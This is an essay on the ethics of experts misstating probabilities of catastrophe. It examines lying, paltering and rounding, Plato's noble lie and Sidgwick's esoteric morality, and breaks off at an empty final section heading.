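# Noble lies and esoteric morality: arguments for and against experts misstating the probability of catastrophe

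## What it means to misstate a probability

A noble lie is a falsehood that people in authority tell for the good of those who hear it. The name comes from Plato's *Republic*, where the rulers tell one to hold their city together. In the nineteenth century the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended esoteric morality, the related idea that an act can be right if someone does it secretly, even though it would be wrong to do it or recommend it openly. Both ideas could apply to an expert who thinks that a catastrophe has a 10% chance but believes that the public would decide better if it heard 3%, or 30%. Philosophers, scientists and officials disagree about whether she may give the public the false number.

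A volcanologist who has studied the mountain above a town thinks there is an 8% chance that it will erupt within a year. At a public meeting, the mayor asks her for the odds. She can say 8%. She can say 2% to keep people from selling their houses in a panic, or 25% to get them to pack emergency bags. She can also say "less than one in five", which is true, or say nothing.

Her 8% is a credence, which is how probable a person takes something to be, expressed as a number from 0 to 100%. One way to give the number a meaning is through bets. She would be equally happy with a prize she wins if the volcano erupts and the same prize if she draws a red ball at random from a bag of 100 balls, 8 of them red. The figure she gives the mayor is her stated probability, which may differ from her credence. She makes a misstatement if she chooses her words to give the town a wrong idea of what she believes,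 though not every misstatement is a lie.

### Lying, misleading, withholding and rounding

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The volcanologist who announces "my probability is 2%" does this, and so does the one who announces 25%. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to fool his interrogators, and he has lied even though the comrade happens to be there.

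"Less than one in five" is a harder case. She believes it, so on this definition she cannot be lying, whatever she hopes the town will conclude from it. Philosophers call a truthful statement made with a deceptive purpose a palter. This statement could easily serve such a purpose, because people take more from the phrase than a numerical range. Hohle and Teigen (2017), in *More than 50 percent or less than 70 percent chance*, found that "over" some percentage draws listeners' attention to the event happening, while "under" draws it to the event not happening. Phrases without numbers have the same effect. Teigen (2025) recalls an experiment with two forecasters, one who called it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who called it "not quite certain". Two thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had a higher probability in mind. He then told another group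 that the price did reach $20, and two thirds of them judged the first forecaster to have been more right. So a speaker can choose a phrase that fits her credence and still sway her audience in either direction.

Silence is not a lie on the traditional definition, which requires a statement, though some writers count any withholding meant to deceive as a lie. But if the observatory has promised to issue a notice whenever the chance passes 5%, its silence amounts to a statement that the chance is below 5%. A California court reasoned this way when it found a prospective juror guilty of perjury for failing to raise his hand in answer to questions. Where there is no such arrangement, the useful test is one from the philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*. On his test, withholding is deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion, and deliberate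 deception when the silent party wants that result. A volcanologist who declines to answer because she knows the town will take silence for safety meets the test for deliberate deception, while one who declines because her analysis is half finished does not.

Finally, suppose she rounds her 8% to "about 10%". People use round numbers and expect others to do the same. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a quiz in which more than half of the percentages participants gave were multiples of 10. Her 8% is not very precise either. Lewis (2017) writes in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that he would not generally trust his own credences much beyond the first significant digit. So "about 10%" is honest, and "about 5%" is probably defensible too. But rounding is dishonest if she always rounds down to keep the town calm.

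### "My probability" and "the risk"

When the volcanologist says "my probability is 8%", her statement is true if 8% is her credence, whether or not the volcano erupts. When she says "the risk is 8%", she also makes a claim about the world, for instance that volcanoes in this condition erupt in about eight years out of a hundred, and she can be sincere but wrong about that.

"My probability is 2%" is therefore a plain lie if her credence is 8%, and "The risk is 2%" is usually a lie too. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, imagine a weather forecaster whose system gives a 30% chance of rain. They note that if he tells viewers the chance of sun is 50%, he lies in the traditional sense, because he clearly does not believe it.

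But if a stated probability is a claim about the world, an expert can mislead people with a figure she thinks is probably true. Suppose the volcanologist is 80% sure that the mountain is in a quiet state, where the yearly risk of eruption is 2%, and gives a 20% chance to a restless state, where the risk is 32%. Her credence in an eruption within a year is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 32% = 8%. If she tells the town only that the risk is 2%, she says something she thinks is probably true, but the figure is a quarter of her own credence.

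The problem is worse for flat statements, which give no number. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili proposes that a speaker lies when she is more confident that her statement is false than that it is true. *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, also by Marsili, applies this to someone who says there are cookies in a jar while giving that a credence of 25%. He is lying, even though he does not fully believe the jar is empty. By this test, a speaker who is 92% confident that the volcano will not erupt this year lies if she says it will. If she says it will not, she at most misleads, by overstating how sure she is. The same holds for any catastrophe to which the speaker gives less than an even chance.

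This looks like a defect, and the philosopher Sam Krauss has a rival test that would count the reassurance as a lie. On his view, which Trpin and colleagues discuss, a speaker lies if she expects a trusting listener to end up further from the credence she thinks appropriate. If the town starts at 10% and she expects "it will not erupt" to bring it down to 1%, she expects the gap between the town's credence and her own to grow from 2 points to 7. Matthew Benton found counterexamples to this test. A listener who is already certain of a falsehood cannot end up further from the truth, yet someone who deliberately confirms him in it is surely lying. Trpin and colleagues agree with Benton about what counts as lying and would call the forecaster's overconfident statement misleading, but like Krauss they would blame the forecaster much as they would a liar.

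Marsili also observes that people judge understatement less harshly than overstatement. If someone thinks a thing probable, "perhaps" sounds prudent and "certainly" sounds dishonest, even when both are equally far from what he believes. It would be a mistake to judge a low figure for a disaster with the same leniency. An expert who says 2% when he believes 8% understates the chance of an eruption, but he also overstates his confidence in safety, claiming 98% when he has 92%. Whether a listener takes this as understating the danger or overstating the safety depends on what he wants to know.

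### One expert, two honest numbers

The volcanologist has so far had a single credence, but experts who disagree with their colleagues often have something like two. Suppose another scientist studies a different mountain, and her own reading of the gas measurements gives a 40% chance of an eruption. Colleagues whose judgement she respects have seen the same measurements and say 5 to 10%. She cannot find a flaw in her reasoning, but she knows she may have missed one. If she gives a quarter of the weight to her own figure and the rest to a typical colleague's 7%, she arrives at about 15%, which is the number she would bet on.

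The 40% is her independent impression, the credence she reaches from her own reasoning before taking into account what other informed people think. The 15% is her all-things-considered credence. The distinction has several names. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a comment by a user called Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias, in which he complained that there was no accepted word for an opinion formed before factoring in the opinions of others. Lewis writes of "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given two such figures for an AI catastrophe.

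Lewis argues that an expert's independent impression is usually more helpful to report than her settled view, even though the settled view is what she actually believes, because other people can then combine her impression with everyone else's without counting anyone twice. In his example, Adam puts a claim at 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie, on their own reasoning, each put it at 0.4. The average is about 0.53. But if Beatrice first moves to 0.6 out of respect for Adam and announces only that, Charlie averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4 and gets 0.6, because he has counted Adam one and a half times.

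*Six Roles for Inclination* describes a medical case in which two equally reliable doctors see a patient and reach opposite diagnoses. After they compare notes, the humble doctor suspends judgement and the stubborn one keeps the original diagnosis. The patient learns that one doctor is undecided and the other confident, and naturally sides with the confident one, though the evidence was evenly split and neither doctor has said anything false.

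The 15% is the better number for someone who must decide tonight whether to move the cattle and has no other expert to consult. So our scientist may honestly give either number, provided she says which it is: "my own analysis gives 40%, but most of my colleagues are much lower, and if I had to bet I would say 15%". Without that label, either number can mislead. A reporter who hears "40%" will probably print it as what she believes. A panel that hears "15%" and averages it with her colleagues' figures will count their views twice. A scientist can also exploit the ambiguity, giving 40% to a town she wants to frighten and 15% to one she wants to soothe, because she could sincerely defend either number. If she leaves off the label for that reason, she is misstating her belief as much as if she had made the number up.

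### Consequences, and the person deceived

Whether any of this is wrong depends on the moral theory. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best consequences; utilitarianism, which judges consequences by happiness, is one form. For a consequentialist, the distinctions among lying, paltering and silence don't matter in themselves. If saying 25% gets people to pack emergency bags and saves lives that saying 8% would not have saved, and nothing worse follows, then she should say 25%. But the consequences include many things, such as the town's trust in the next warning, so a consequentialist may end up as strict about lying as anyone else, provided the facts of each case justify it.

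The rival view is that lying wrongs the person deceived, even when it turns out well for him. The usual explanation is that it undermines his autonomy, his control over his own life. Lepoutre (2024) sets out this objection in *Mobilizing Falsehoods* before defending some political falsehoods against it. If an organiser plays down the risk of arrest, a protester who cares a great deal about avoiding it may act against his own goals. A wine grower might accept an 8% chance of losing everything but refuse a 25% chance. If the volcanologist believes the chance is 8% but tells him 25%, and he sells, she has made a decision that was his to make. Most people who hold this view treat the wrong as serious but not absolute, and would allow a lie to prevent a massacre.

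Immanuel Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. He discussed the case in his 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, a reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant. Kant defined a lie as any intentionally untruthful declaration to another person, and he thought it always harms humanity in general, even when it harms no particular individual, because it corrupts the source of right. On this view an expert may not answer untruthfully with 2% or 25%, however many lives depend on it. Because the ban applies to untruthful declarations, it does not obviously cover "less than one in five" or silence.

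### Four claims behind any noble lie about a probability

Anyone who doesn't share Kant's absolute ban on lying has to look at the facts to judge whether stating a false probability is justified. Justifying it by the good it does requires four claims to all be true. If the speaker is 80% confident of the first, and 80% confident of each later one given that the earlier ones are true, she should be only about 41% confident that all four are true.

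1. Her credence is better than the audience's. Track records bear on this: of the events to which she gave 8%, did about eight in a hundred happen? For a catastrophe without precedent no such record exists, and disagreement among experts becomes the main evidence, usually against her. Lewis points out that most people who believe they hold private evidence against a consensus are mistaken, and that the natural test is to publish it and see whether other experts move. An expert who hides her real number from everyone gives up that test.

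2. The truth would lead to a worse decision. Experiments and surveys can check this by giving people accurate probabilities and watching what they do, and so can the history of frank warnings. A speaker's hunch that the public panics, or shrugs, is weak evidence.

3. The false figure would lead to a better decision. This does not follow from the second claim. People may respond badly to 8% and worse to 25%. They may also practise discounting, which means reducing a stated probability because they expect exaggeration. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, and it buys nothing. The evidence here comes from experiments that vary the stated figure and from formal models of speakers and listeners who anticipate each other.

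4. The costs of deceiving are smaller than the gain. Exposure, the audience's discovery that the stated probability was not the speaker's credence, is the most obvious cost. Documented cases show how often it happens and what it does to trust. The outcome alone will seldom give her away: a quiet year has a 98% chance if the risk is 2% and a 92% chance if it is 8%, so the town learns almost nothing from one. That sounds like good news for the liar, but slow detection has a price for everyone else. Trpin and colleagues simulated a rational agent who tries to work out the bias of a coin while listening to a liar's predictions. Their results suggest that lies about uncertain matters do more damage to the listener's beliefs in the long run than outright lies do, because such lies often come true by luck and the listener goes on trusting the liar for longer. The authors offer this as a hypothesis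 for testing on people.

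## Plato's noble lie

In the *Republic*, a dialogue Plato wrote in Athens in the fourth century BC, Socrates and two of Plato's brothers, Glaucon and Adeimantus, design a just city. Farmers and craftsmen supply it, soldiers called Auxiliaries defend it, and a small class of Rulers governs it. Socrates later says that the Rulers must be philosophers, who study for decades until they know what goodness is. He discusses in four places who may lie in this city. Scholars cite these passages by Stephanus numbers, the page numbers and letters of Henri Estienne's 1578 edition, so 382a refers to the same passage in every translation.

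### Falsehood in the soul and falsehood in words

Socrates first raises the subject when he asks whether a god would ever deceive anyone (382a-d). He says that gods and people alike hate one kind of falsehood above all, which Paul Shorey translates as "the veritable lie" in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). This is being ignorant and mistaken, in one's own soul, about the things that matter most. A falsehood in words is only a copy of that state, and Socrates thinks it is sometimes useful. People may lie to enemies, or to a friend who is about to do something bad out of madness or folly, when the lie works like a medicine. They may also make up stories about the distant past, where nobody knows the truth, if they keep the stories as close to the truth as they can. A god needs none of these lies, because he has no enemies to fear and no mad friends, and he knows the past.

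Baima (2017), in *Republic 382A–D*, explains why Socrates calls the spoken lie a copy. A liar has to look like someone who holds the false belief, so he imitates ignorance. The volcanologist who announces 25% has to pass for someone whose credence is 25%. Baima also concludes that the false beliefs Plato thinks nobody could want are those about how to live and what to pursue. These always do harm, because they set a person's soul against itself, while other false beliefs may help or harm. He rejects the alternative reading that Plato means ignorance of the Forms, the unchanging objects, such as Beauty itself, that his philosophers come to know. A wrong figure for an eruption is neither kind of mistake, so nothing here forbids the volcanologist to give one.

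### A medicine for physicians only

She fares worse in the next passage (389b-d). Socrates says that if falsehood is useful to people only as a medicine, only physicians should use it. In the city the Rulers are the physicians. Only they may lie, either to enemies or to citizens for the city's benefit. A private citizen who lies to the Rulers does something at least as bad as a patient who deceives his doctor, or a sailor who deceives the pilot about the state of the ship. The Rulers are to punish any craftsman they catch lying, and Socrates, quoting Homer, names prophets, healers and carpenters.

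The mayor asks the volcanologist for the odds because he, or the voters, will have to decide what to do, so she is in the position of the sailor who reports on the ship. Socrates would punish prophets, the nearest thing Plato's city has to forecasters, if they lied. His permission to lie would cover a mayor who hears 8% from the volcanologist and announces 25%. It would cover her only if she were also in charge, as a scientist who runs a ministry with emergency powers might be.

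### The earth and the metals

Socrates introduces the noble lie (414b-415d) after describing how the city educates its young. He asks whether he and his friends could contrive one of the useful lies they have just been discussing, and he hesitates for some time before telling it. *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'* (Barney 2022), a lecture handout, gives a full translation.

The story has two parts. In one, the citizens are told that their upbringing was like a dream, and that they were really underground, where the earth was shaping them, their weapons and their tools. When they were complete, the earth, their mother, sent them up. They must therefore defend the land as they would a mother and think of their fellow citizens as brothers.

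In the other part, the god who made the citizens mixed gold into those who are fit to rule, silver into the Auxiliaries, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children mostly take after their parents, but because all the citizens are related, gold parents sometimes have a silver child and silver parents a gold one. So the god commands the Rulers to watch the metals in the next generation more carefully than anything else. If their own child has bronze or iron in its soul, they must send it down to the farmers and craftsmen without pity, and if a farmer's child has gold or silver, they must promote it. An oracle has said that the city will be destroyed when someone of iron or bronze guards it.

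That oracle predicts catastrophe, and Socrates seems to believe the prediction. In Book VIII (546a-547a) he describes how the city will eventually fall in just this way, after unfit people have become its guardians. He invents a god to vouch for a danger he thinks is real. An expert would do something similar if she gave the town her honest 8% but pretended that a more famous observatory had calculated it. She would go further than Socrates if she changed the 8% to 25%.

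Socrates also hopes that the Rulers, above all, will believe the story (414c), and he says he will try to persuade them and the soldiers first, then the rest of the city (414d). Glaucon sees no way to convince the first generation, but he thinks their sons and later generations could come to believe it. If this works, eventually nobody in the city will know that the story is false. A Ruler who grew up believing it is not lying when he teaches it to his children. The volcanologist, by contrast, still knows that her credence is 8%, and her plan works only while she and anyone she has told keep the secret.

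### The rigged lottery

The *Republic* also describes a lie that only the Rulers may know about. Socrates wants the best of the guardians, who include both Rulers and Auxiliaries, to have the most children, so the Rulers hold a lottery for partners and rig it (459c-460a). A man who draws no partner will then blame his luck instead of the Rulers. Socrates says the Rulers will need "a considerable dose of falsehood and deceit" (Benjamin Jowett's translation), which he again compares to medicine. They must keep the rigging secret because the guardians would otherwise quarrel.

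The rigged draw for partners is the closest Plato comes to describing a misstated probability. Suppose ten men enter a draw for five partners. Each thinks he has an even chance, but the Rulers have already decided which five will succeed. They hide the true odds because revealing them would cause trouble, and because they think the city does better if the men believe false ones. Plato does not require that the Rulers be able to defend the scheme openly to the men it affects, a requirement that later philosophers impose.

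Rowett (2015), in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, calls the lottery in Plato's breeding programme genuine lying, because the Rulers know something that the people affected must not know. She denies that the story of the metals is like this. If she is right, an expert who wants to cite Plato in defence of stating a false probability has to cite the breeding programme, which is a much less attractive precedent than the noble lie.

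### What "noble" and "lie" translate

The Greek phrase is *gennaion pseudos*, and translators disagree about both words. *Gennaion* literally means "well-born", which suits a story about the citizens' shared birth. Gonda, in *A New Interpretation of the Noble Lie*, counts 13 uses of the word in the *Republic*, describing people, animals, food and even tyranny, among other things, but only once something a person says. Malcolm Schofield (2007), in *The Noble Lie*, quotes a note by G. R. F. Ferrari, who thinks the lie is grand or noble because of its civic purpose. Ferrari adds that the word also had a colloquial use, in which the phrase would mean a massive, out-and-out lie, much as "grand larceny" means a large theft. On that reading, the adjective does not express Plato's approval of lying.

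The meaning of *pseudos* matters more, because the word covers any falsehood, including an honest mistake or a piece of fiction. Francis Cornford translated the whole phrase as a "bold flight of invention". If the story is only a fiction, or a metaphor that its hearers gradually come to understand, then it does not support someone who announces a false number as her real opinion, because people will take a figure like "25%" literally.

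Schofield thinks "lie" is exactly the right word, and he has support from Socrates, who introduces the story as one of the lies that he and his friends were "just now speaking" of. Those included lies to enemies and to mad friends, which work only if the hearer believes them. Sevelsted, in *Myth and Truth in Republic 2-3*, argues against the usual view that the city's myths are political falsehoods, and finds even the discussion at 382a-d more concerned with the truth in myths than most readers suppose. That may be so at 382, but at 389b Socrates is plainly talking about rulers who lie to enemies and citizens.

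### What the story is for

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the story as racist propaganda. As Rowett summarises his account, the story is meant to deceive people into accepting a class system that has no basis in nature. Readers who think better of Plato often accept part of this account, supposing that Socrates intends the story for the farmers and craftsmen, who cannot follow the philosophical case for the Rulers' authority and need a myth to make them consent.

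This fits badly with what Socrates says. Barney points out that Socrates names the Rulers, with or without the soldiers, as his main audience each time he introduces the story, and that the story builds up to an order only the Rulers can carry out, which is to demote their own children if they are unfit. That would be odd in propaganda for a ruling race. Barney thinks this order is the point of the whole story, because the wrong people will end up in charge unless people can move between classes, and powerful parents find it very hard to pass over their own children. On her reading, the Rulers are the friends who are about to do something foolish, and the story is their medicine.

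Popper still has a case. Farmers and craftsmen learn from the story that a god gave them the lesser metals, and however fairly the Rulers sort the young, a person with iron in his soul has no share in ruling. The lottery looks even more like what Popper feared, since there the Rulers do breed people and deceive them about it. It also matters whether a farmer's gifted child could rise in practice. G. F. Hourani argued in 1949 that only the guardians' children receive the education Socrates describes, which would make the promise of promotion empty. Rowett answers that all the children must share it, at least at the start, because in the story everyone acquires their metals during that education. *Plato's Republic*, an introduction to the dialogue, likewise says that the schooling must at first include all the city's children. This interpretation is more charitable and probably better, though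 it is harder to defend because Socrates compares the guardians' education so favourably with a shoemaker's (456d).

Scholars also disagree about which part of the story is false. Gonda notes that Socrates asks for *one* noble lie and then makes two claims, that all citizens are brothers born of the earth and that some brothers rightly rule over others. Either claim could be true without the other. Glaucon interrupts after the first claim, before Socrates mentions the metals, to say that Socrates had good reason to be ashamed of telling such a lie, and Socrates agrees. Gonda concludes that the first claim is the lie and that Plato means the ranking of citizens to be true of his ideal city. Socrates later calls the two parts one myth (415a), but a myth can contain independent claims, some of them true.

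Barney reaches the same result by a different argument. Plato thinks that people differ in ability and that parents do not reliably pass their ability on to their children, so the myth of the metals is true as a metaphor. The story that citizens were born from the earth is false even as a metaphor, because it attributes to nature a kinship that the city's customs and stories create.

If Barney and Gonda are right, believing the false part of the noble lie helps to produce the bond it describes, because citizens who believe they are brothers will treat each other more like brothers. By contrast, telling a town that the probability of an eruption is 25% does not make the volcano more likely to erupt. But people who expect a bank run or a war may help to bring it about, so overstating the probability of either could cause it.

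Rowett denies that the story deceives anyone. She argues that the "birth" is the moment when young people of about 18 or 20 leave school and become citizens. Until then they have lived among likenesses of the truth, like the prisoners in Plato's later image of the Cave, who take shadows on a wall for the real world. A philosopher who has left the Cave can see that he really was underground and dreaming, in the sense the story intends. So the Rulers will believe the story because of what they know, and they can teach it with a clear conscience. She says its message is that fairness means judging young adults by what they can do, regardless of who their parents are. In her view, Socrates hesitates to tell the story because his well-born listeners will hate that message. She reports that Schofield thinks he hesitates because it is shocking for an ideal city to need a falsehood at all.

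Rowett gives the best explanation of why the Rulers are told the story first. But her account of the embarrassment doesn't fit Glaucon's interruption. He calls the story a shameful lie before he has heard anything about metals or promotion, so he cannot be reacting to the loss of inherited privilege. She also accepts that the claim that the citizens were born from the earth remains literally false, and that ordinary citizens will believe the story without seeing why it is true. Barney suspects that the Rulers themselves would not fully believe it, just as people often don't fully believe the founding stories of their own countries.

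### Whether an expert meets Plato's conditions

Together, these passages allow a lie only if the liar rules the city, benefits the people deceived, hates lying and knows what is good. An expert whose probability estimate is disputed has trouble meeting each of these conditions, some more than others.

An expert is usually not a ruler, as the comparison with the sailor showed. Plato allows only the Rulers to lie, which protects their dignity but also keeps their lies consistent, because they share the same knowledge and act together. Experts act separately, so their lies can conflict. Suppose two volcanologists both believe the probability of an eruption is 8%, but one says 2% to calm the town and the other says 25% to rouse it. The town then sees a fierce scientific dispute that doesn't exist and that neither expert intended to create.

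Whether the volcanologist benefits the people she deceives depends on who counts. Socrates speaks of the benefit of the city at 389b and the good of the subjects at 459d, but what benefits the city can harm some of its subjects. The guardian who draws nothing in the rigged lottery loses something for the city's sake. A false estimate of 25% might save lives in the town as a whole and still ruin the wine grower who sells his land because of it. The lie to a friend has a stricter condition, that the friend be mad or foolish. To rely on that precedent, the volcanologist would have to show that people who heard 8% would behave like madmen, not just that they would choose differently from her.

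An expert can meet Plato's requirement that philosophers hate lies (485c-d, 535d-e). Schwartz's *Falsehood and Lies in Plato's Political Thought* is among the works that discuss how this requirement can be consistent with letting them lie. Baima suggests that Rulers who dislike lying will lie only when it is truly necessary, which makes sense because people who lie easily tend to decide often that it is necessary. But Socrates also asks the Rulers to hate involuntary falsehood, which is saying something untrue without knowing it. An expert who hated her own mistakes that much would want other people to check her 8% estimate, and they can't check it if she hides it. She could show it to a few colleagues in private, but then more people would have to keep the secret.

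Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet. Anne Wiles, who defends Plato against the charge of dishonesty, holds that only people who know the art of governing may use lies as medicine. Plato sets that standard extremely high. Gonda emphasises that the philosopher-rulers have knowledge of the Good, while Socrates says that he has only beliefs about it (506e, 534b-c, 540a). Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance does not know whether it will happen. If the catastrophe is unprecedented and her colleagues disagree about it, she also can't claim to know its probability in the way an insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year.

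Even an expert with the right number would know only part of what Plato's physician knows. A physician who gives a drug needs to understand the disease, what the drug will do, and what it is to be healthy. Doctors who kept the truth from their patients often knew less about the last two than they thought. The volcanologist would need to know how the town would respond to 25% and whether that response would be good for the people in it. She can't learn either from studying gas and lava. Plato does not trust even his Rulers, the best-qualified liars he can imagine, to get everything right. In Book VIII, they miscalculate the proper time for breeding, in the same programme for which they rigged the lottery, and the city's decline begins with that error.

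A defender of the expert might point out that Socrates proposes the noble lie without having the knowledge he demands of the Rulers. But he proposes it for an imaginary city and openly tells his friends that it is false. To justify deceiving a real town based on a disputed 8% estimate, the volcanologist needs a different argument, one that lets an unsure person lie when the likely good outweighs the likely harm.

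## Sidgwick's argument for esoteric morality

Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) taught moral philosophy at Cambridge and was a utilitarian, so he judged a lie by its effects on happiness. On this view, most of Plato's conditions don't apply. The liar need not rule a city or know what goodness is, but she does need good reason to think that her lie will do more good than harm, counting all its effects. Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, contains the classic argument that some lies pass this test only if they stay secret. He makes it in a chapter on truthfulness (Book III, chapter VII) and again in one on how a utilitarian should treat ordinary moral rules (Book IV, chapter V).

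Suppose an epidemiologist thinks there is a 10% chance of a severe pandemic within five years. Parliament is about to vote on a stockpile of vaccines and protective equipment, and a committee asks her for the odds. She expects the members to ignore a 10% risk but to vote for the stockpile if she says 30%.

### Weighing a kind lie

Sidgwick first asks whether Common Sense, his term for the moral opinions that ordinary people share, makes truthfulness an absolute duty, and he finds that it doesn't. People let a lawyer say untrue things for a client, within limits. They think we may kill in self-defence, so it would be strange if we could not also lie for that purpose. They also accept some lies that benefit the hearer. Most people would lie to an invalid if the truth might cause a dangerous shock, and nobody minds telling children fictions about things they are better off not knowing.

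If we ever allow a lie told out of kindness, we need a way to decide which lies are permissible. The only way Sidgwick sees is to weigh the gain from each lie against the risk he thinks every lie poses to "mutual confidence", people's trust in each other's word.

The epidemiologist therefore has to weigh the better chance of a stockpile against the harm if people stop trusting epidemiologists. The comparison with the invalid helps her less than it might seem, because the truth itself would hurt the invalid, whereas she fears only that the committee would make poor use of the 10% figure. She is also speaking on the public record, where many more people could discover the lie than in a sickroom. And the argument won't persuade anyone who would tell the invalid the truth. Sidgwick mentions Kant's view that a liar throws away his own dignity, but he doesn't refute it and only observes that most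 people don't go that far.

### A false number that produces the right concern

Sidgwick next considers "pious fraud", or lying for the sake of religion. People in his day mostly condemned it, but some defended a subtler version. They said that ordinary people can take in the most important religious truths only "in a shell of fiction", so someone who tells the fiction as fact is really being truthful. Sidgwick thinks this argument shows that the idea of truthfulness is unclear. A listener forms the belief that the speaker states and then draws further conclusions from it, many of which the speaker can foresee. A candid person tries to ensure that both the belief and the conclusions are true. The pious deceiver says something false so that listeners will draw a true conclusion from it.

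If we replace the religious truth with "this risk deserves a stockpile", the shell of fiction becomes a false number that produces the right level of concern. Suppose the stockpile costs £1 billion and would save £20 billion if the pandemic came. Parliament should then buy it at any probability above 5%, and the true probability is 10%. But the epidemiologist believes that the members divide any probability a scientist gives them by three. If she says 10%, they will hear about 3% and refuse. If she says 30%, they will hear 10% and buy the stockpile, as the true figure supports. She can claim to have told them the truth in the only form they could absorb.

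This defence is weak because other people will use the same number for other purposes. Suppose a hospital would put off building a maternity ward if the chance of a pandemic were above 20%, and its planners take published figures at face value. The true chance is 10%, so they should build, but they will wait after hearing the 30% figure that corrected Parliament's mistake. A false number can leave everyone who relies on it with the right estimate only if they all misread it by the same factor, and the epidemiologist cannot arrange that. She can foresee the hospital's conclusion as easily as Parliament's, so she has to take it into account too.

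Sidgwick thinks the opposite compromise, which forbids lies but allows misleading truths, is more common. The epidemiologist could avoid the question by describing the last severe pandemic. Moralists call this method *suppressio veri*, suppressing the truth. Or she could suggest something false (*suggestio falsi*) by saying that one model gives 30%, without adding that she distrusts it. Sidgwick reports that other people consider it mere formalism to allow these methods but forbid lying. They have a point, since a committee member who later learns that she distrusted the model will probably feel as badly treated as if she had lied.

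### Whether permitted lies defeat themselves

One traditional argument is that a moralist can't sensibly permit such lies, because they would stop working once people knew they were permitted. If everyone knew that epidemiologists may inflate risks in a good cause, nobody would believe their figures, and the inflated figure of 30% would achieve nothing. Sidgwick gives three replies, which help the epidemiologist to very different degrees.

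Sidgwick first says that a loss of trust is sometimes welcome. Secrets are safer if people who pry into them without any right to know expect to be lied to, and it is no bad thing if criminals can no longer rely on the word of honest people. Even if the lies eventually stop working, they are useful until then. None of this helps the epidemiologist, because the committee has every right to ask its question and she will want it to believe her next time too.

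He also points out that people do not form their beliefs by reason alone, so a lie may keep some of its power even when everyone knows that the speaker may tell it. Jurors know that a defence advocate has a duty to make his client's story sound as plausible as possible, yet a skilful one often leaves them with the impression that he sincerely believes in the client's innocence. In the same way, a committee that expects experts to exaggerate may be more alarmed by 30% than by 10%. This psychological claim is plausible but needs testing. The advocate is also a poor comparison for the epidemiologist. In court a prosecutor argues the other side, and the jurors know whom each lawyer represents. The committee has asked the epidemiologist for her own opinion, which makes her more like a witness. Even in the advocate's case, Sidgwick speaks of "hypocrisy" and leaves open how far anyone can justify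 it.

His remaining reply is that someone can be right to act on a rule that would do great harm if everyone acted on it. He accepts that whatever is right for him must be right for all persons in similar conditions, but those conditions can include facts about what other people will do. The agent must know that other people do not generally accept his rule, and he must have "a reasoned conviction" that his act will not do much to make them accept it. Anyone who meets both conditions may act on the rule. If many people start doing so, nobody can meet the conditions any longer, and acting on the rule is no longer permitted. Sidgwick concludes that the danger of spreading distrust is a strong reason to tell the truth but not a conclusive one.

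### Lies that anyone may tell, and lies that only a few may tell

In Book IV Sidgwick returns to exceptions and gives the example of a man who lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. A utilitarian forbids lying because it misleads the hearer and weakens people's general trust in what others say. Here misleading the questioner is useful, and if people come to distrust everything anyone says about how he voted, the ballot is only more secret, which is the purpose of the law. The same is true for every voter, so the man is following a rule a little more complicated than "never lie", and he can wish everyone to follow it.

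Nobody can check the epidemiologist's credence, just as nobody can check how someone voted in a secret ballot. But the law keeps votes secret to protect voters, whereas the committee asks for her credence because it needs to know it. If all experts misstated their credences, people would learn to distrust every stated probability, and the committee could no longer find out what experts believe. So she can't recommend stating 30% as a rule for everyone in her position.

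She has to claim instead that her lie does good because few people tell lies like it. Sidgwick thinks some acts are like this. An army marching over a bridge might break it, but nobody would say a single traveller tends to. A sensible doctor who sets a diet may advise an occasional lapse, and a poem gains from a few irregularities in its metre. His main example is celibacy. If everyone refused to have children, a utilitarian would have to call it the worst of crimes. Yet we let people stay single if they like, because we are sure enough others will marry.

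Sidgwick sees a fundamental difference between lying and celibacy. People marry because they want to, and they would still want to if everyone agreed that they needn't. They tell the truth partly because they believe that lying is wrong, and he expects that belief to decay and vanish once people generally agree that anyone may lie if he likes. So a society can openly permit celibacy but not the occasional useful lie. Someone who tells such a lie depends on others to keep believing that lying is wrong, which he no longer fully believes himself.

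### A profession whose members reason alike

Every epidemiologist who puts the chance at 10% and has dealt with the public can reason as this one does. They trained in the same departments, read the same journals and give evidence to the same committees. If she finds the argument convincing, she has little reason to think the others will not.

Keeping her lie secret does not solve this problem. A well-hidden lie does satisfy Sidgwick's requirement that the act should not spread the practice, because her colleagues can't imitate a lie they have never heard of. But each of them can independently decide to tell the same lie and hide it just as well. Sidgwick recognises this when he imagines a society made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians, who accept his theory and apply it intelligently. No member could justify a lie while thinking that others in the same position should not tell it,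 because he would have no reason to expect them to act differently. A profession whose members share evidence, training and concern for the public is a small society of this kind. When several of its members tell the committee 30%, their lies also seem to confirm one another.

She might answer that most of her colleagues are not utilitarians, and that they learned as students to report what they find and would no more inflate a probability than invent a patient. If that is true, it could meet Sidgwick's condition, but he requires a reasoned conviction, not a hope. If she has heard colleagues say that the public needs a bigger number, she has evidence that her lie would not be exceptional. If they really are honest, her lie depends on their honesty, because the committee will believe her 30% only if epidemiologists usually say what they think.

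Or she might say that the argument applies to very few people. A government has one chief medical adviser, and perhaps only he can persuade Parliament with a false figure. Sidgwick allows exceptions for a class of people with unusual qualities of intellect, temperament or character. But he treats these, like the voter's lie, as exceptions that an enlightened society could accept as valid for everyone in the class. The adviser would have to be content for his successors, and his counterparts in other countries, to do the same. Once the public understood that chief medical advisers follow this rule, it would start to discount their figures.

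### Four degrees of secrecy

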